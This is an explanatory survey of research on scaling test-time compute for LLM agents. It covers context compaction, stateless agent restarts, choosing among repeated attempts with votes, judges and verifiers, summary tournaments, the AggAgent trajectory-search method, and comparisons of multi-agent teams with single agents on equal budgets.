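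### Compressing or restarting the context

Li and colleagues did not test methods that compress the context, because these shrink it instead of adding compute. Such methods could shift the plateau if the length of the history limits the agent. The most common is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter text from which the agent continues. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems routinely did this by 2026, well before the context window was full.

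Compaction also reduces the number of tokens the model reads. The average coding trajectory in the earlier cost calculation starts with 4,400 tokens of instructions and adds 1,100 at each step. At that rate, the model would read 22.8 million tokens over 200 steps. If it replaced its history with a 5,000-token summary every 40 steps, it would read about 6.2 million, including the calls that write the summaries, and its context would never exceed 54,000 tokens. Measuring the budget by context length, as Li and colleagues did in their tests, would therefore make it look as if this agent had done very little work.

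The difficulty is choosing when to compress and what to keep. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* describes two common rules. One is to compress only when the context is nearly full, but by then stale text has already affected the agent's decisions for many steps. The other is to compress at fixed intervals, but this may happen in the middle of a subtask and delete details that the agent still needs. A summary of the hotel search that keeps the hotels' names but drops their cancellation terms would send the agent back to pages it has already read.

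Compression has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues tested SLIM, an existing method that periodically summarises the trajectory, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored higher than the standard agent on BrowseComp (13.4% vs 12.6%) but lower on a set of difficult expert questions (14.5% vs 20.5%). The standard agent made only about 14 searches per BrowseComp question, so there was probably little history to compress.

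Training can improve the summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewards the model for completing the task and applies the same reward to the text of its summaries. This raised scores on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, without increasing the maximum context length. Scores did not improve consistently in runs without compaction.

The longest experiments use agents that discard the conversation. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, gave research agents up to a billion tokens to improve programs that a computer can score. One run of CORAL, an existing system that keeps long-running sessions, made its last improvement after 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions made no tool calls. Restarting the agents didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation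 in which it had decided to stop.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, every session starts with an empty conversation. An outside program stores the candidate solutions and their measured scores. In each round, an advisor agent reads a summary of these solutions and scores and assigns experiments to worker agents. A worker sees only the task, its assignment, its current solution and the latest feedback. The program keeps the best solution, so the agents can't lose it by revising it.

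One task was to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Using GPT-5.5, the new system matched the best rival's final result with 93% fewer tokens, and each of its three runs beat all nine runs of the other systems. On each of four large software projects, it trailed the best rival after 175 million tokens but led after 700 million, though with only one run per system.

The advisor's assignments account for part of this advantage, so Zhang and colleagues also removed individual features. Without the workers' restricted contexts, the optimised program was 5 to 11 cycles slower after a further 100 million tokens and 224 cycles slower after a full run of a billion, so a short experiment would have missed most of the slowdown. Such tests cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per run, and they cover tasks where a program can score every attempt. An agent booking a hotel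 has no such score for deciding which of its earlier results to keep.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison by Liu and colleagues (a different Liu), who ran coding agents in single sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents improved faster than independent sampling at first but fell behind it as the sessions grew, so several shorter sessions could do better than one long session on the same budget.

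## Running independent attempts and choosing one

Several short sessions produce several results, and a selector has to pick the one that the user receives.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 sixteen times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All sixteen attempts succeeded on 209 tasks and all sixteen failed on 73, so the choice of attempt matters only on the other 218. Picking an attempt at random would succeed on 70.9% of tasks, the same as running the agent once. A perfect selector would reach 85.4%, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt (pass@16). Li and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between pass@*k* and a real selector's accuracy.

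### Measuring the gap

Li and colleagues tested repeated attempts on the same mix of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks that they used for longer trajectories. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@*k* by about half on average, enough to raise a 20% success rate to 30%. They tried three ways of choosing an attempt without access to the right answer: taking a majority vote, having the model compare two attempts at a time and keep the better one until one remained, and having the model judge each attempt separately as right or wrong. All three scored below pass@*k*, and in some cases the results got worse with more attempts.

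Li and colleagues tested 8 and 16 attempts on coding and tool use with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the gap remained. Voting was the best selector with few attempts, but its performance began to level off at eight. Pairwise comparison scored lower but improved faster as the number of attempts grew.

Using a stronger model as an outside judge did not close the gap either. GPT-5 generally judged the models' work less well than the models themselves did. On coding tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash had attempted, self-judgment scored 17% to 18% in three repeated runs and GPT-5 scored 14% to 15%, so random variation in the judging doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that a model finds its own way of working easier to assess.

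GPT-5 may have scored lower partly because it was a stricter judge. When attempts are judged separately, the score is how often the judge recognises correct ones, so it penalises rejecting good work but not accepting bad work. A judge that approved everything would score perfectly. Being stricter could be an advantage when GPT-5 has to pick one attempt.

### Votes, scores and comparisons

A majority vote needs no further model calls, but it works only when different attempts can give matching answers. *KARL* (2026) points out that voting suits names and numbers but not open-ended writing, where no two attempts produce the same text.

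Like a vote on single actions, a vote on whole attempts fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran the open model GLM-4.7-Flash eight times on each of 150 BrowseComp questions in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. A single attempt was right 27.4% of the time and a majority vote 32.7%, although at least one of the eight attempts was right on 59% of the questions (pass@8).

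Choosing the answer with the highest reported confidence did much better, at 51.3%. Althoubi, by contrast, found that confidence weighting never improved a vote over single answers. A search agent may have better grounds for its confidence, because it has either found a page that confirms the answer or failed to find one. Confidence was much less useful for open-ended work. On a set of difficult health questions, the most confident of eight responses from MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 8.8 points, compared with 9.7 for a single response.

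A model can instead read the answers and judge them, either one at a time or together in a list. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) compared these options using GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. One attempt scored 55.8%. With four attempts, a vote scored 56.8%, separate scoring 59.4%, and a judge that saw the whole list 63.0%. At least one of the four attempts was correct on 69.1% of questions (pass@4), so the list judge achieved about half of the possible gain over a single attempt. It can compare the answers with each other and, unlike a vote, can choose a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached. Its lead over separate scoring is only six questions, but it also scored highest when the team used the same selectors inside other search methods.

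Running four complete attempts improved the score more than the other methods did. Choosing among four proposals at each step scored 58.8%. Beam search, which keeps the two most promising partial attempts after each step, scored 57.0%. A variant that divided the search into separate subtrees scored 55.8%, no better than one attempt. Choosing among proposals at each step did best on the hardest level, but by only one question out of 26. The team fixed the number of candidates at four but did not equalise the token cost across methods.

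The team also tested having the agent stop and reflect on its progress. Reflecting at every step lowered the score slightly, to 55.2%. Reflecting only after steps that a judge had scored very poorly gave 56.4%, one more correct answer than the baseline.

Mixing models made the attempts more varied. Two attempts by GPT-4.1 gave a pass@2 of 60.5%. Replacing one with an attempt by Claude 3.5 raised this to 64.2%, even though Claude 3.5 answered only 42.4% of the questions correctly on its own. With four attempts, pass@4 was 69.1% for GPT-4.1 alone and 74.5% for four different models. These figures assume a perfect selector. A random choice among the four models' answers would be right 47.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4.1 alone, so adding weaker models raises the best achievable accuracy but can lower accuracy when the selector is poor.

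Developers can also train a model to score attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports results for one such model, SWE-RM, on SWE-bench Verified. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 62.2% when SWE-RM chose among four attempts and 61.6% when it chose among eight, compared with about 59% for a random choice. Qwen3.6-27B scored 66.2% and 67.6%, compared with about 65%. Eight attempts used roughly eight times as many tokens as one and gained about three points. Another scorer, the OpenHands Critic, judged unfinished attempts. At one of its later checkpoints, it came within about a point of SWE-RM on Nemotron's attempts while using less than a third of the tokens.

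Switching to a better model can be cheaper than running several attempts and choosing one. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that running Kimi K2.6 three times on each Terminal-Bench task and choosing among the results added 4.8 points and cost $91.65 in total. A single run of a proprietary model scored 5.5 points higher for $65. Compressing the agent's history cut the cost of the three runs to $58.01.

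### Letting a program check the results

Selection is much easier when a program can check each result. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so one valid proof among a hundred attempts is enough. A test suite does nearly the same for software if it covers the behaviour the user wants.

Wang and colleagues studied tasks of this kind, in which a scorer rates every submission and only the best one counts. They ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors and formalising mathematics. Each agent used Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is

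*μ* + *σ* · *a*(*N*)

where *a*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task about classifying the nodes of a graph, the agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts a best score of 70.3 from ten agents, close to the measured 69.1, and 81.7 from a hundred. The first nine extra agents therefore add 18 points, and the next ninety add only 11.

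Across the 12 tasks, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, and 50 achieved 81% to 100%. There was no verification gap, so only the quality of the attempts limited the results. In one formalisation task, the average agent scored 3.5 out of 100 and the best of a hundred agents scored only 19.0. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored higher but varied little from run to run, so it had less to gain from repeated attempts.

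An agent that repairs software often has no complete test suite, so it has to write tests itself. In TEX, a system from Salesforce, several agents each write a patch and a test file. TEX runs every patch against every test file and returns the results to the agents, which revise their work in the next round. These results are compact and come from running code, so no model has to read the full trajectories. But a failure can mean that either the patch or the test is wrong, and if all the agents misread the request in the same way, incorrect patches may still pass their tests.

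Random test inputs often produce the same output from a correct program and a faulty one. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes an agent that studies the candidate programs and searches for inputs that make them behave differently. If two programs disagree on a valid input with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong, though the selector still has to work out which. On five sets of competitive programming problems, the agent improved on existing selection methods by up to 10% to 15%.

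### Attempts that are too long to compare

Without such a program, a model has to judge the attempts. A single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so eight don't fit in a context window. The simplest solution is to show the judge only the end product. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) gives its judge the final answers for search tasks and the submitted patches for most of its coding tasks. In Terminal-Bench, the agent changes the state of a machine and there is no separate patch to extract, so the judge has to compare three complete trajectories.

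An agent's final answer may leave out evidence the judge needs. For example, two agents searching for a hotel might each report a refundable room for 130 euros. If only one of them entered the dates, the trajectories would show the difference but the answers would not.

Computer-use trajectories are especially hard to compare because much of the evidence is in screenshots. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, the 2025 paper on Agent S3, first turns each attempt into a "behavior narrative", a short account of what the agent did and what changed. A judge then compares the narratives and picks one attempt. The system's best score on OSWorld came from five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5, with Opus writing down the facts and GPT-5 choosing. Tang and colleagues report that this setup reached 72.6%, 4.7 points below their own tree search with the newer GPT-5.2.

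*MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that making four attempts instead of one raised success on the web benchmark WebVoyager by more than 20 points for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same model judge chose the best attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. If the judge mistook a failed attempt for a success, it could choose that attempt and then score it as a success, so the experiment cannot reveal a verification gap.

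Even people find these attempts hard to grade. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the trajectories as long and ambiguous and provides human-labelled examples for testing automatic judges. *VeriCUA* (2026) checks more carefully than a simple judge by using an agent to look for evidence that each task requirement was met. This takes tens of tool and model calls per trajectory, about ten times as many as a simple judge. When a recording holds no evidence for a requirement, the agent gives no verdict. Its developers recommend it more for filtering training data than for interactive use.

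### A tournament of summaries

Kim, Yang and colleagues shorten coding attempts into summaries and use these both to choose between attempts and to start new ones. Their procedure has five stages:

1. The agent makes 16 independent attempts, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. The model writes a structured summary of each attempt, covering its diagnosis, main decisions, progress and failures.
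3. The program pairs up the summaries. The model votes eight times on each pair, and the winner advances. Two rounds reduce the 16 attempts to four.
4. The agent makes 16 new attempts from a clean start, with the four winning summaries in its prompt.
5. The model summarises the new attempts, and a full tournament picks the one to deliver.

One delivered result therefore takes 32 attempts, 32 summaries and 216 votes. The researchers chose this design after tests in which summaries worked better than complete transcripts, and comparisons in pairs worked better than in groups of 4, 8 or 16. More votes per pair helped, with diminishing returns from about eight.

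The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified and on 88 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pass@16 refers to the first 16 attempts.

| Model | SWE-bench: one attempt | Full procedure | Pass@16 | Terminal-Bench: one attempt | Full procedure | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 47.0% | 59.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 86.0% | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.1% |
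| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 83.4% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 37.9% | 48.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 69.8% | 79.0% | 31.3% | 38.6% | 51.1% |

All five models improved on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but each still finished 8 to 13 points below what a perfect selector could have achieved with the first 16 attempts alone. Much of the gain came from the tournament. For Sonnet 4.5, a tournament over the first 16 attempts reached 73.6% on SWE-bench and 54.6% on Terminal-Bench, and the second set of attempts added about two points to each. The attempts in the second set were shorter because the agent could go straight to the relevant file or avoid a known error. For Opus 4.5, the average number of steps fell from 41 to 14 on SWE-bench and from 24 to 12 on Terminal-Bench.

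In a test on 100 SWE-bench tasks, agents did better when the earlier attempts they reused were selected rather than picked at random. Sonnet 4.5's average success rate rose from 69.9% to 70.9% when each new attempt received the summary of one earlier attempt. It rose to 75.1% with four randomly chosen summaries and to 78.1% with four selected by tournament. Several summaries let the agent see where earlier attempts agreed and differed. In one database task, for example, Opus 4.5 noticed that successful and failed attempts had interpreted a condition differently, and adopted the correct interpretation.

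Reuse also spreads mistakes. In the second set of attempts, the number of SWE-bench tasks that Opus 4.5 solved all 16 times rose from 209 to 350, but the number it failed all 16 times also rose, from 73 to 94, so pass@16 fell from 85.4% to 81.2%. When none of the four summaries came from a successful attempt, new attempts succeeded only 0.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% when all four did. Much of that difference reflects task difficulty, since hard tasks produce fewer good summaries. Opus 4.5 still solved one SWE-bench task and five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed in all 16 first attempts, though 16 more independent attempts might also have solved some of these.

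Kim, Yang and colleagues also measured how often the judge chose correctly between a summary of a successful attempt and a summary of a failed one. In the first tournament, Opus 4.5 was right 67% of the time on SWE-bench and 78% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. They think Terminal-Bench is easier to judge because command output often shows whether the attempt worked, whereas success on SWE-bench depends on hidden tests and small differences in code. On SWE-bench, accuracy fell from 69% in the first round to 56% in the last, after the earlier rounds had settled the easier comparisons.

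### An agent that searches the attempts

Summaries can omit details that turn out to matter. Lee, Yen and colleagues propose AggAgent, which keeps the complete trajectories and gives another agent tools to look through them.

The agent starts with the question and a few statistics on each attempt, such as its length and the tools it used. It retrieves all the final answers and notes where they disagree. It can then search a trajectory for particular words or read a range of steps before writing its own answer. For the hotel task, it might find that two attempts disagree about the cancellation deadline, search both for "cancellation", and read the step where one opened the hotel's terms. The tools only read stored text, so the agent makes no new web searches and needs no copy of the original environment.

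Lee, Yen and colleagues tested it on four sets of search questions and two sets of open-ended research tasks, using 100 to 155 tasks from each. Each of three open models made eight attempts per task and then combined them. The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks. Voting doesn't work on three of the benchmarks, so its average uses the single-attempt score for those three.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
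|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Most confident answer | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Model reads all final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| Model reads summaries of all attempts | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, bringing the total to about eight and a half times the cost of a single attempt. Reading only the final answers added 3.7%, and summarising every attempt added 41%.

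With GLM-4.7-Flash, AggAgent improved most over reading only the final answers on open-ended research, where it scored about 10 points higher on average. Its advantage on the four search benchmarks was about 3 points, and on one of them it was a single question out of 150. When the final answers already include the right one, reading the rest of the trajectories often adds little.

Summaries did worse than final answers on open-ended research because they dropped detail that belonged in the report. Kim, Yang and colleagues found summaries useful for coding, but they compared them with complete transcripts placed in the prompt and only had to pick the better attempt. AggAgent also avoids loading complete transcripts by reading only the passages it requests.

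The method doesn't need the agents' private reasoning, which some commercial models hide. Removing this reasoning lowered the average score by 2.8 points for GLM-4.7-Flash, by 1.3 for Qwen3.5-122B, and by almost nothing for MiniMax-M2.5.

Using a stronger model to combine the attempts helped here, unlike in the tests with GPT-5 as a judge. When MiniMax-M2.5 combined GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts, the average score rose, and the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, exceeded pass@8. This is possible because AggAgent can assemble a correct answer from attempts that were each wrong, whereas a selector can only return one of the existing answers. MiniMax-M2.5 is also better at answering these questions itself, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge and reasoning rather than its ability to compare attempts.

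Lee, Yen and colleagues also tested a version of AggAgent that returns one of the existing answers instead of writing a new one. It remained competitive on some search tasks, where an attempt is usually either right or wrong, but did much worse on open-ended research. One report may have the best sources and another the clearest account of the risks, so choosing one loses the strengths of the other. A combined report can keep both, but there is no definitive way to check that it is better. In these tests a model graded each report against a list of criteria, which may favour a report that covers more points even if a reader would prefer a shorter one.

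## Teams of communicating agents against one agent on the same budget

An agent that merges eight attempts only after they finish cannot prevent two of them from reading the same pages. Agents in a team exchange messages while they work, so they can divide the task in advance and correct each other along the way. But every message takes tokens to write and read, and a single agent could have spent those tokens on the task itself.

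### Four arrangements and the calls they need

Kim and colleagues compared one agent with four ways of organising several. Applied to the hotel search, these are:

- Separate workers and a merger: each agent searches alone, and a program joins their reports. This is a control for parallel work without teamwork.
- Coordinator and workers: an extra agent gives each worker a district, reads the findings after every round and sends new instructions.
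- Peers in debate: each agent proposes a hotel, reads the others' arguments and revises its choice over several rounds.
- Mixture: a coordinator directs the workers, who can also message each other.

The table shows how the number of model calls grows, ignoring constant factors. *n* is the number of workers, and *k* is the maximum number of iterations per worker, or per worker per round if there are rounds. *r* is the number of rounds the coordinator runs, *d* is the number of debate rounds, and *p* is the number of rounds of messages between workers.

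| Arrangement | Model calls | Average turns measured |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | *k* | 7.2 |
| Separate workers and a merger | *nk* + 1 | 11.4 |
| Peers in debate | *dnk* + 1 | 26.1 |
| Coordinator and workers | *rnk* + *r* | 27.7 |
| Mixture | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | 44.3 |

In the experiments, the coordinator ran up to five rounds with three workers, each of which had three iterations per round. That allows 5 × 3 × 3 + 5 = 50 calls. Three peers debating for three rounds could make 28 calls.

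### Gains on finance, losses on planning

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, agent arrangement and benchmark. The nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every system had the same tools and task instructions. Three of the benchmarks are new to this report: Finance Agent has questions that an entry-level analyst might handle, Workbench has office tasks such as managing email and calendars, and PlanCraft has crafting puzzles from Minecraft. The scores are averages over the models.

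| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Coordinator and workers | Peers in debate | Workers and merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | about 55% |
| Workbench | 100 | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| PlanCraft | 100 | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
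| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 34.4% | 27.8% | 32.2% | 35.0% |

On financial analysis, the team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent, in relative terms. On PlanCraft, every team did worse than one agent, with losses ranging from 39% for the mixed team to 70% for the separate workers.

Records of individual runs suggest why. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move six blocks into the grid and craft the wall. In the coordinator's team, one worker researched the recipe, which takes a single step to look up. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third did necessary work, and the messages between them used up tokens.

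On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then company filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another without covering enough of the question. In the team, one worker researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None had to wait for another's findings, and the coordinator combined the three reports.

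These examples fit the idea that a team helps when a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other. But the PlanCraft team had to split the work whether or not splitting it was useful. A coordinator that could assign the whole puzzle to one worker would presumably lose much less performance.

A simpler possible explanation for much of the finance gain is that three agents search more widely than one. The separate workers exchanged no messages and still scored about 57% higher than one agent. The benchmark grades answers against experts' lists of criteria, and three joined reports may meet more of those criteria than one.

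### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues intended to give every system the same budget. They say they matched the maximum number of iterations, giving the single agent more rounds to make up for its lack of parallel workers, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for all systems. But their configuration stops the single agent after 10 iterations and allows the coordinator's three workers a total of 45.

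The measurements show a large difference too. Kim and colleagues define overhead as

overhead = (*T*ₜₑₐₘ − *T*ₒₙₑ) / *T*ₒₙₑ

where *T* is the number of turns. It came to 58% for the separate workers, 263% for the debate, 285% for the coordinator's team and 515% for the mixture. More turns could still fit into the same number of tokens if each turn were shorter, but the reported successes per token rule this out. On average, the single agent and the coordinator's team had almost the same success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%. With equal token use, they would also have had almost the same number of successes per token. The team had less than a third as many, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens.

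On PlanCraft, the teams lost half the score while using more tokens, which is strong evidence against dividing that kind of task among agents. But the finance result doesn't show how a single agent would have done with three times the tokens.

### The evidence for a 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 scores. Its two main terms for the number of agents, *n*, are

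(0.040 − 0.236 *P*) · log(1 + *n*)

where *P* is the single agent's score. All the quantities are in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket is zero at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the bracket is negative and more agents lower the predicted score.

The crossing point is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The slope is also uncertain. Scores on the same benchmark tend to be correlated, and when Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that allows for this, the *p*-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

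They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the separate term for the single agent's score passed the stricter test. But that term's coefficient is positive, which means that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. It does not show that extra agents help less on those tasks. A related term gives the conclusion some support (*p* = 0.030). It shows that arrangements that spread errors more, by one measure, lose more performance where the single agent is strong.

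The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. This count matches the published scores if a team "helps" whenever the best of the four arrangements beats the single agent. Each benchmark used only 20 tasks, so a typical score has an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. A single agent that gets a lucky score on those tasks is more likely to land above the threshold, and the same score makes the teams look worse by comparison. Chance alone would therefore produce some of the agreement.

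The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373), down from 0.513 on the first four benchmarks alone. A simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the coordination measurements add very little. They could hardly add more, because Kim and colleagues give each arrangement a single value for each measurement, such as overhead or message density, and use that value for every benchmark. The equation therefore can't account for any difference in coordination overhead between PlanCraft and finance.

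It did pick the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations. With three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the mixture would do best each time, and it was wrong each time. Other arrangements led, and all three models gained from a team:

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The weaker agents gained more, which is consistent with the threshold. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

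### Two measures of spreading errors

In the study, separate workers amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. The first figure cannot mean that the workers failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed more than half the tasks, and doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

Kim and colleagues use two measures. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. For the separate workers, the average success rates give (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18, or 18% more failures. Across arrangements, they report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the other measure, which estimates from the text of the runs how much extra work arises when coordination fails. It is highest for the workers who never communicate, even though the study counted no coordination failures among them.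 Neither this estimate alone nor its interaction with the number of tools had a significant effect on scores.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They capped the total number of tokens a system could use for intermediate reasoning and divided that total among the members of each team. They did not count prompts or final answers, which favours teams because their members have to read each other's messages.

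Tran and Kiela took their questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, where each answer depends on several linked facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Besides debate, they tested a chain in which each agent passes its result to the next, a group of specialists that includes a fact extractor and a sceptic, and an ensemble whose members answer separately before a judge picks one answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both question sets.

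| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Chain | Debate | Specialists | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no system produced useful reasoning. At 1,000, the single agent was clearly ahead, because splitting the budget left each team member with few tokens for reasoning. By 10,000, three of the four teams had almost caught up, and only the chain was still well behind.

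Tran and Kiela count two systems as tied when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. This is a lenient standard, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and one agent scored 41.9%, so the claim that one agent can "match or outperform" a team fits some cases less well than others.

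Systems could use fewer tokens than the cap allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 217 to 286 tokens of visible reasoning, depending on which of the two systems answered correctly. The chain averaged 483 to 565 but was less accurate, at 28.7% compared with 33.1%. It considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and it often drifted away from the question. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent answered 124 correctly that the chain got wrong, and the chain answered 72 that the single agent got wrong, mostly where the single agent had explored too little.

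### The argument from lost information

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of *C* can always do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*, because it could write the messages itself and continue from there.

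Real models use their context imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela point out that when a single agent uses only a degraded version of its context, the theorem no longer determines whether it or the team does better. They tested this with Qwen3-30B by damaging the context in four ways. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random words, the single agent still did better than the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly ahead. Masking tokens produced a similar but weaker reversal. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed slightly ahead even at the highest level. An agent's long history resembles the irrelevant sentences much more than the random words, so these tests give limited support to the idea that a chain of agents would handle a long history better.

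The inequality also doesn't account for the effort needed to work out an answer. A chain of thought is derived from the context, so it adds no information in this sense, yet the single agent's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 42.6% as it was allowed to think longer. Messages from other agents could help in the same way.

For agents that act, the theorem's most important assumption is that the team's messages contain only information from *C*. This held for Tran and Kiela's systems because they had no tools. In the hotel search, however, three workers may open pages that a single agent never reaches. Their messages then contain facts missing from the single agent's context, so the theorem does not apply.

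### When a team should win in theory

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, calculate when several agents should beat one agent with the whole budget. In their main model, every worker answers the same yes-or-no question. They describe a worker by its bias μ, where accuracy is (1 + μ)/2, so a worker with 55% accuracy has a bias of 0.1.

A message of *m* tokens costs about 2*m*, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If each of *N* workers uses *x* tokens of computation and reports to one coordinator, the total is

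*N*(*x* + 2*m*)

Shorter messages use less of the budget but lose more information. The model represents this loss by multiplying the bias by a factor γ(*m*) between 0 and 1 each time an agent passes on a message. The loss is greatest in a chain of agents that only relay a result. At γ = 0.9, five hand-offs leave 59% of the original bias. A chain can still be worthwhile if each agent adds new evidence, for example by running a search or a test.

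The coordinator's context window, *W*, sets another limit. All the reports must fit, so

*Nm* ≤ *W*

With a context window of 200,000 tokens and reports of 2,000 tokens, one coordinator can use at most 100 workers, whatever the budget. A hierarchy avoids this limit by having each coordinator read only *b* reports and pass a summary up to the next level. If the window were unlimited, there would be no reason to use a hierarchy, since a coordinator that reads every report has at least as much information as one that reads summaries.

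Each level of the hierarchy takes a majority vote. For workers that are only slightly better than chance, one level multiplies the bias by

α = γ(*m*) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)*g*)

where ρ is the correlation between the workers' errors and *g* is the gain from a vote among *b* independent workers, which is 1.5 for three and 1.875 for five. Take groups of five with ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. Then α = 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 1.875) = 1.45, and accuracy rises from level to level until it reaches a plateau. With ρ = 0.8 and γ = 0.8, α is 0.94. Every level then weakens the result, and a deep enough hierarchy ends up guessing. This switch at α = 1 is the phase transition in the title.

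Even a hierarchy that improves accuracy may be a poor use of the budget. Suppose a single agent's bias grows with its compute as *x*^β, while the team's grows with the number of workers as *N*^*s*, where

*s* = log α / log *b*

Until the team or the single agent levels off, the team can win only if *s* is greater than β. In the example, *s* is 0.23, and three levels with 125 workers, each right 55% of the time, reach about 65% accuracy. One agent with 125 times the compute would reach 63% if β is 0.2 and 71% if β is 0.3. This comparison leaves out the compute used for the team's messages. Voting among independent workers multiplies a small bias by at most √*b*, so *s* cannot exceed 0.5. This kind of team therefore cannot beat a single agent whose bias grows faster than the square root of its compute.

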